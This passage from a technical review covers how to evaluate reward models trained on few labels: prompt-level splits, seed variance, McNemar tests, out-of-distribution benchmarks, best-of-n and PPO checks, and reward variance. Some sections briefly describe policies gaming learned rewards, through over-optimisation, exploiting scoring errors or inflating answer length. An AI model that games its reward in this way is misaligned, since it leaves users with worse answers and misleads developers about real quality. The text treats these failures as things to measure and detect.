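| Liang and colleagues, self-training | None, but a capable starting judge | Slightly better than training on labels |
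| Shen and colleagues, stronger model alone | None | 5 to 12 points worse than the real labels |

Sun and colleagues had people rate responses with the same instructions as GPT-4, and the two sets of ratings matched in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the rating. They did not measure how many human labels GPT-4's ratings replaced.

The evidence is weakest for projects with the fewest labels. Pace and colleagues used about 32,000 human comparisons to start training their scalar reward models on summaries. A model trained on too few labels may produce poor pseudo-labels and pass its errors on to later rounds, as He and colleagues warn. *GFRIEND* worked with 3,000 comparisons, but it used human labels to check every verdict.

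## Testing whether the learned reward can be trusted

A reward model trained on few labels can rank pairs like those in its training data well and still reward a policy for the wrong behaviour. No single test catches every such failure, so the table lists six, in the order a project would normally run them.

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole prompts | Whether the model can judge prompts it has not trained on | Mistakes common to the training and test labels |
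| Repeat over seeds | How much of a gain could be chance | Errors that every run makes |
| Plot accuracy against the number of labels | How many labels a method saves | Whether the saving carries over to other prompts |
| Test on out-of-distribution pairs | Reliance on shortcuts and on the source of the labels | Weaknesses that the new pairs do not cover |
| Best-of-n selection at rising n | Whether the highest scores go to good responses | Responses that the starting policy almost never writes |
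| Short policy training | Slow learning, and policies that exploit scoring errors | Failures that need longer training, and errors that the judge shares |

### Splits, seeds and learning curves

The held-out set should consist of whole prompts, with every pair from those prompts kept out of training. If a labeller ranks nine responses to a prompt and the developer splits the resulting 36 pairs at random, most responses in the test pairs also appear in training pairs, so a network can score well by remembering those responses. Prompts can also recur across public datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* removed training pairs that shared a long run of text with any benchmark prompt. Malik and colleagues made sure the prompts in RewardBench 2 did not overlap with twenty widely used evaluations.

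Random mistakes in the held-out labels shrink the measured differences in accuracy between models. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a model with true accuracy *a* has a measured accuracy of 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) = 0.2 + 0.6*a*. A measured gain of 2 points then corresponds to a true gain of 3.3 points.

Comparing two methods takes several runs of each, because a difference between single runs may be due to chance. The runs should use different seeds and, where labels are few, different training comparisons, because a small sample may be unusually good or bad. In the seed experiments described earlier, held-out accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points. At that upper value, with five runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/5), or about 0.5 points. If the standard deviation were 2 points, as it might be with a few hundred labels,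 the standard error would be about 1.3 points.

A new method can appear to beat a baseline only because it was tuned more. Suppose the two are equally good and scores vary by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 20 runs is on average 1.9 points above the mean, and the best of five is 1.2 points above. If developers try 20 settings of the new method and five of the baseline and report the best of each, the new method will look 0.7 points better on average. To avoid this, they can choose the settings on one held-out set, rerun them with new seeds and measure the results on a second held-out set.

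A learning curve shows how many labels a method saves. The developer trains with the new method and with ordinary training on, for example, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 comparisons, and plots the accuracy of each. If the new method reaches 68% with 2,000 comparisons and ordinary training needs 4,000, the new method halves the labels needed for that accuracy. Small errors in measured accuracy can make such ratios imprecise. If each doubling of the data adds 2 points, a 1-point error changes the ratio by a factor of √2, so a measured twofold saving could be anywhere from 1.4-fold to 2.8-fold.

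### How large a difference is more than chance

An accuracy p measured on n independent pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on separate sets of n pairs, the standard error of the difference is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).

For accuracies of 70% and 72% on 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference is √((0.2100 + 0.2016)/1,000), or about 2.0 points. The 2-point difference is only one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. On 8,000 pairs the standard error falls to 0.7 points, and the same difference is 2.8 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce.

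This calculation is too pessimistic when both models judge the same pairs, as they normally do. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which model is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs on which exactly one model is right. If the first model alone is right on b pairs and the second alone on c, the test statistic is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

and a value beyond about ±2 is unlikely to be chance. Suppose one model gets 720 of 1,000 pairs right and another 700. If they differ on only 80 pairs, the split must be 50 to 30, and z = 20/√80 ≈ 2.2. If they differ on 300, the split is 160 to 140, and z ≈ 1.2. The accuracies are identical in the two cases, but only the first is good evidence of a difference. Papers that publish each model's verdict on every pair let readers run this test, while accuracies alone do not.

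The table shows the standard error of the difference, in percentage points, for accuracies near 70%.

| Held-out pairs | Unpaired | Paired, models differ on 20% of pairs | Paired, models differ on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 8,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

These figures all assume that the pairs are independent. Pairs from the same prompt usually are not, because a model that misunderstands the prompt may get all of them wrong. If a set of 1,000 pairs has ten from each of 100 prompts, and errors within a prompt have a correlation of 0.2, it gives about the same precision as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 360, independent pairs. The developer can allow for this by resampling whole prompts many times and recording how much the difference varies.

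Several methods show some of their largest gains on HHH-Alignment, which has about 200 comparisons, so each one changes the score by half a point. With 40,000 training comparisons, the Generalizable Reward Model gained 8.4 points, or 17 more correct answers. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the standard error is 4.3 points and the gain is 1.9 standard errors. A paired test would give a z of 2.7 if the two models differed on 41 comparisons and 1.9 if they differed on 81. Duan and colleagues reported a gain of 13.3 points for their Bayesian method, which is less likely to be chance because it is 3.2 standard errors even without pairing. With the newer Gemma, however, the two methods gained only 1.3 and 3.6 points at that data size, or about three and seven comparisons. The unpaired standard error is about 3.5 points, so these gains could easily be chance.

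### Pairs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution tests should use prompts from another source and responses from models that did not write the training data. Results for each kind of pair are more useful than an average, since two reward heads can have the same average score on a benchmark while one is much better at reasoning and the other at spotting invented details.

In most benchmarks, one response counts as better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can follow preferences that differ between users. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. The models then wrote a prompt to suit each response and paraphrased it twice. In one example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a short, formal answer, while a request for an explanation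 at a safety workshop for teenagers suits a long, casual one.

Each response is therefore right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four responses in the same order, so it would get exactly half the pairs right and choose the best response a quarter of the time.

| Reward model | Pairs correct | Best of four correct | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
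|---|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, asked to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, used as a verifier | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Any model that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |

These include the highest scores among the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested. The scalar model matched a language model about 30 times its size and was much less sensitive to wording. But it still chose the wrong response half the time after training on 26 million pairs, so more data of the usual kind may not solve the problem. A small dataset from a few annotators could be worse, because it mostly reflects one group's preferences.

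Language models wrote all the prompts and responses in RMGAP, and some of the prompts may not have a clear best response. Zhou and Li also did not test whether a high score on RMGAP leads to a better policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ran this test for another benchmark of individual preferences. That benchmark's ranking of reward models correlated at only 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n selection and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. For two older benchmarks of the same kind, the correlations were at most 0.14.

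### Best-of-n selection and policy training

For the best-of-n test, a developer can sample 256 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and use random subsets for every smaller n. The learned reward model selects the highest-scoring response from each set, and people or a gold reward model judge the selected responses. If the quality of these responses stalls or falls as n grows, over-optimisation has begun. With human judges, the number of prompts limits precision, and a win rate near 50% on 200 prompts has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

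The sampled responses must also differ in quality, because a poor reward model does as well as a good one when nearly every response is right. Malik and colleagues generated responses with the Tulu 3 8B SFT model because stronger models answered too many of the test questions correctly in most of their 16 attempts.

Best-of-n selection can only choose among responses the policy already writes. For n = 256, the usual formula gives a KL divergence of about 4.5, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. The last test is therefore a short run of the planned training algorithm on the real policy. The developer should save the policy at intervals, have people or a gold reward model judge each version, and record response length and KL divergence. The gold reward model should have a different backbone from the learned one, since models with the same backbone share some errors.

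*R-Align* (2026) shows why this run is worth doing. Two generative reward models had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and each was then used to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, while the other collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised a policy's chatbot score mainly by making its answers longer, whereas answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

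### Does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness?

RewardBench 2 scores predict performance in best-of-n selection fairly well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select from 16 responses on seven evaluations, including mathematics, code and factual questions. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Of the benchmark's six areas, factuality was the best predictor. Scores on its mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and code well.

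The link to PPO is much weaker. The table gives correlations calculated from Malik and colleagues' published scores for the 17 reward models in their PPO experiments.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the three deliberately bad ones | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| The nine that share the policy's lineage and cover its prompts | 0.72 | −0.26 |

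The correlation of 0.72 across all 17 reward models depends on the three bad ones. Without them it becomes strongly negative, mainly because of the lineage mismatch described earlier. Among the nine well-matched models the correlation is −0.26, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few models and policies that all scored within 1.2 points of each other. The benchmark can therefore identify a reward model too poor for PPO, but it can't rank the adequate ones. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with three other benchmarks, so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2.

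A benchmark closer to the intended use can predict policy results better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu SFT model but using a different algorithm. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. One likely reason is that the paper's benchmark covers the same abilities as the policy evaluation. For a project with a narrow purpose, a few hundred carefully labelled pairs of its own may therefore be more informative than a general leaderboard.

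### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Accuracy measures only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a policy learns slowly when the reward variance, the variance of the scores across its responses to a prompt, is low, however accurate the reward model is.

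The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible response. If π(y) is the probability of response y, r(y) its score and R the average score, the gradient of R with respect to that logit is

π(y)[r(y) − R].

The squared length of the gradient is Σ π(y)²[r(y) − R]². Because probabilities never exceed 1, this is at most the reward variance, Σ π(y)[r(y) − R]². The policy's gradient is therefore close to zero when all the likely responses get nearly the same score.

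Suppose that a policy writes a good answer or a mediocre one, each with probability 0.5, and almost never writes nonsense. One reward model scores good, mediocre and nonsense answers 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them 1, 0.98 and −1. Both rank the answers correctly and use the same range. But the reward variance is 0.25 with the first model and 0.0001 with the second, and the gradient for the good answer falls from 0.25 to 0.005. Nearly all of the second model's range separates nonsense from the other answers, which doesn't help a policy that already avoids nonsense.

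Razin and colleagues showed that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too, so a weak gradient cannot grow quickly. The time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The result holds for ordinary language models that generate one token at a time.

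For the simple policy above, Razin and colleagues also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can make it fast if it gives a single good response a very high score. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may partly explain why accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

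To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard and trained five reward models on its labels. The five differed in how many of their training prompts came with responses from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, rather than from other models. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed closer together but kept in the same order.

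| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the gold score more than training on ArmoRM's own scores, which had a variance of 0.256. After one epoch, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from very few reward models,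 one of which was accurate but slow by design, so they do not show that accuracy is harmful.

Accuracy mattered more in longer training, where gold scores under the learned reward models levelled off sooner and could fall. In another experiment, which used four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and did not give the largest gain in gold score. A developer should therefore measure both accuracy and variance on the policy's own responses. Measuring variance requires no labels, only scores for several responses to each prompt, with all reward models rescaled to a common range.

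*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adjusts the accuracy measure to give more weight to ranking errors that would do more harm in policy training. The adjusted measure usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

### Better techniques or better data?

If small tests and unequal tuning can produce apparent gains, some techniques may be worth less than their papers suggest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* goes further, arguing that advanced training techniques have brought little improvement and that the main obstacle is poor preference data. It trains all its reward models with the plain Bradley–Terry loss and focuses on improving the labels.

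The developers curated the data in two stages. In the first, annotators checked labels under a strict protocol. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but made the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled further pairs, guided by similar pairs that people had already judged. Over eight rounds, the developers tested the current reward model on the human labels and looked for new pairs resembling those it got wrong. They brought in up to eight similar pairs for each one the model misjudged, and one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence.

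The first stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage covered the rest of the 40 million without further human work. It used language-model judges and two reward models, one trained only on human-checked labels, to decide which existing labels to keep. Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs that remained. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, which suggests the number of fully verified pairs may be nearer 100,000. Each annotation cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

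The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Data curation helped explain the improvement. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set brought almost no gain, whereas 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to pass the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained against the new reward model also did better, averaging 40.9 on four chatbot tests, compared with 34.4 when trained against the better of two earlier Skywork models.

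A smaller experiment compared ways of checking labels by hand. The starting reward model averaged 71.0. Adding pairs that annotators had checked using only the conversation raised the average to 71.4. The average was 72.1 when annotators also had a language model's notes on what to look for, and 74.2 when they followed the full protocol with tools. Each method used a different set of pairs, and the sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be chance. The gain from the full protocol is much larger, which suggests that careful checking helped more than simply having a person look at the pairs.

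The direct evidence against techniques is weaker. Several groups had modified the loss or architecture of an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Gemma 2. Two of these variants scored 95.0 and 94.4 on RewardBench, slightly above the original's 94.3, but averaged 71.0 and 65.0 over all seven benchmarks, below the original's 71.2. The developers acknowledge that this result covers only one series of models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had earlier reported in *Skywork-Reward* (2024) that the plain Bradley–Terry loss beat every alternative they tried on a curated set of 80,000 pairs, only about 14,000 of which had human labels. Those alternatives changed how the loss depends on the gap between scores, so the result is little evidence about text losses, pretraining or data augmentation.

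Both experiments used more than a few thousand comparisons, but pretraining on forum votes, the Bayesian method and next-state prediction all gave their largest gains with a few thousand or fewer. The Bayesian method, for instance, matched ordinary training on RewardBench with about a twentieth of the comparisons. When labels are this scarce, much of the result depends on what the network gets from sources other than the labels, which these techniques are designed to improve. A network trained on millions of good labels can learn most of what it needs from them.

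The two views may therefore both be right about different amounts of data, although each has weak points. Many of the gains from techniques were measured with small backbones, noisy public datasets and lightly tuned baselines, and some shrank when researchers switched to a newer backbone. Much of the curated data, meanwhile, reflects the judgement of language models far larger than the reward model. Calling this "data" instead of "technique" is partly a choice of words, because the second stage is a form of pseudo-labelling with a human-trained check.

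### An experiment that would separate the two views

A fair test would give both approaches the same annotator hours instead of the same number of labels. If a quick label takes one minute and a carefully checked one takes three, 100 hours yields 6,000 quick labels or 2,000 checked ones. The experiment would train reward models on each set, with and without a technique such as the text loss. If language models also labelled pairs, they would label the same ones in all four conditions.

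Four conditions, three labelling budgets, two backbones and five seeds would make 120 final runs, as many reward models as Malik and colleagues trained. Every condition would get the same number of trial settings, and the final settings would be chosen on a separate held-out set. The tests would include several thousand out-of-distribution pairs, best-of-n selection and a short policy run with human judges.

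If the technique adds 5 points with quick labels and nothing with checked ones, it is mostly making up for bad labels, and a project should spend its money on checking if checked labels also give the better reward model. If the technique adds 5 points with both, its benefit does not depend on label quality, and a project should use it whichever labels it buys. If the gain is large at the smallest budget and disappears at the largest, the dispute is mainly about how many labels a project has. With a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the difference between the gains with quick and checked labels would have a standard error of about 0.9 points for each backbone and budget, so the experiment could easily detect a 5-point gain but not a 1-point gain.
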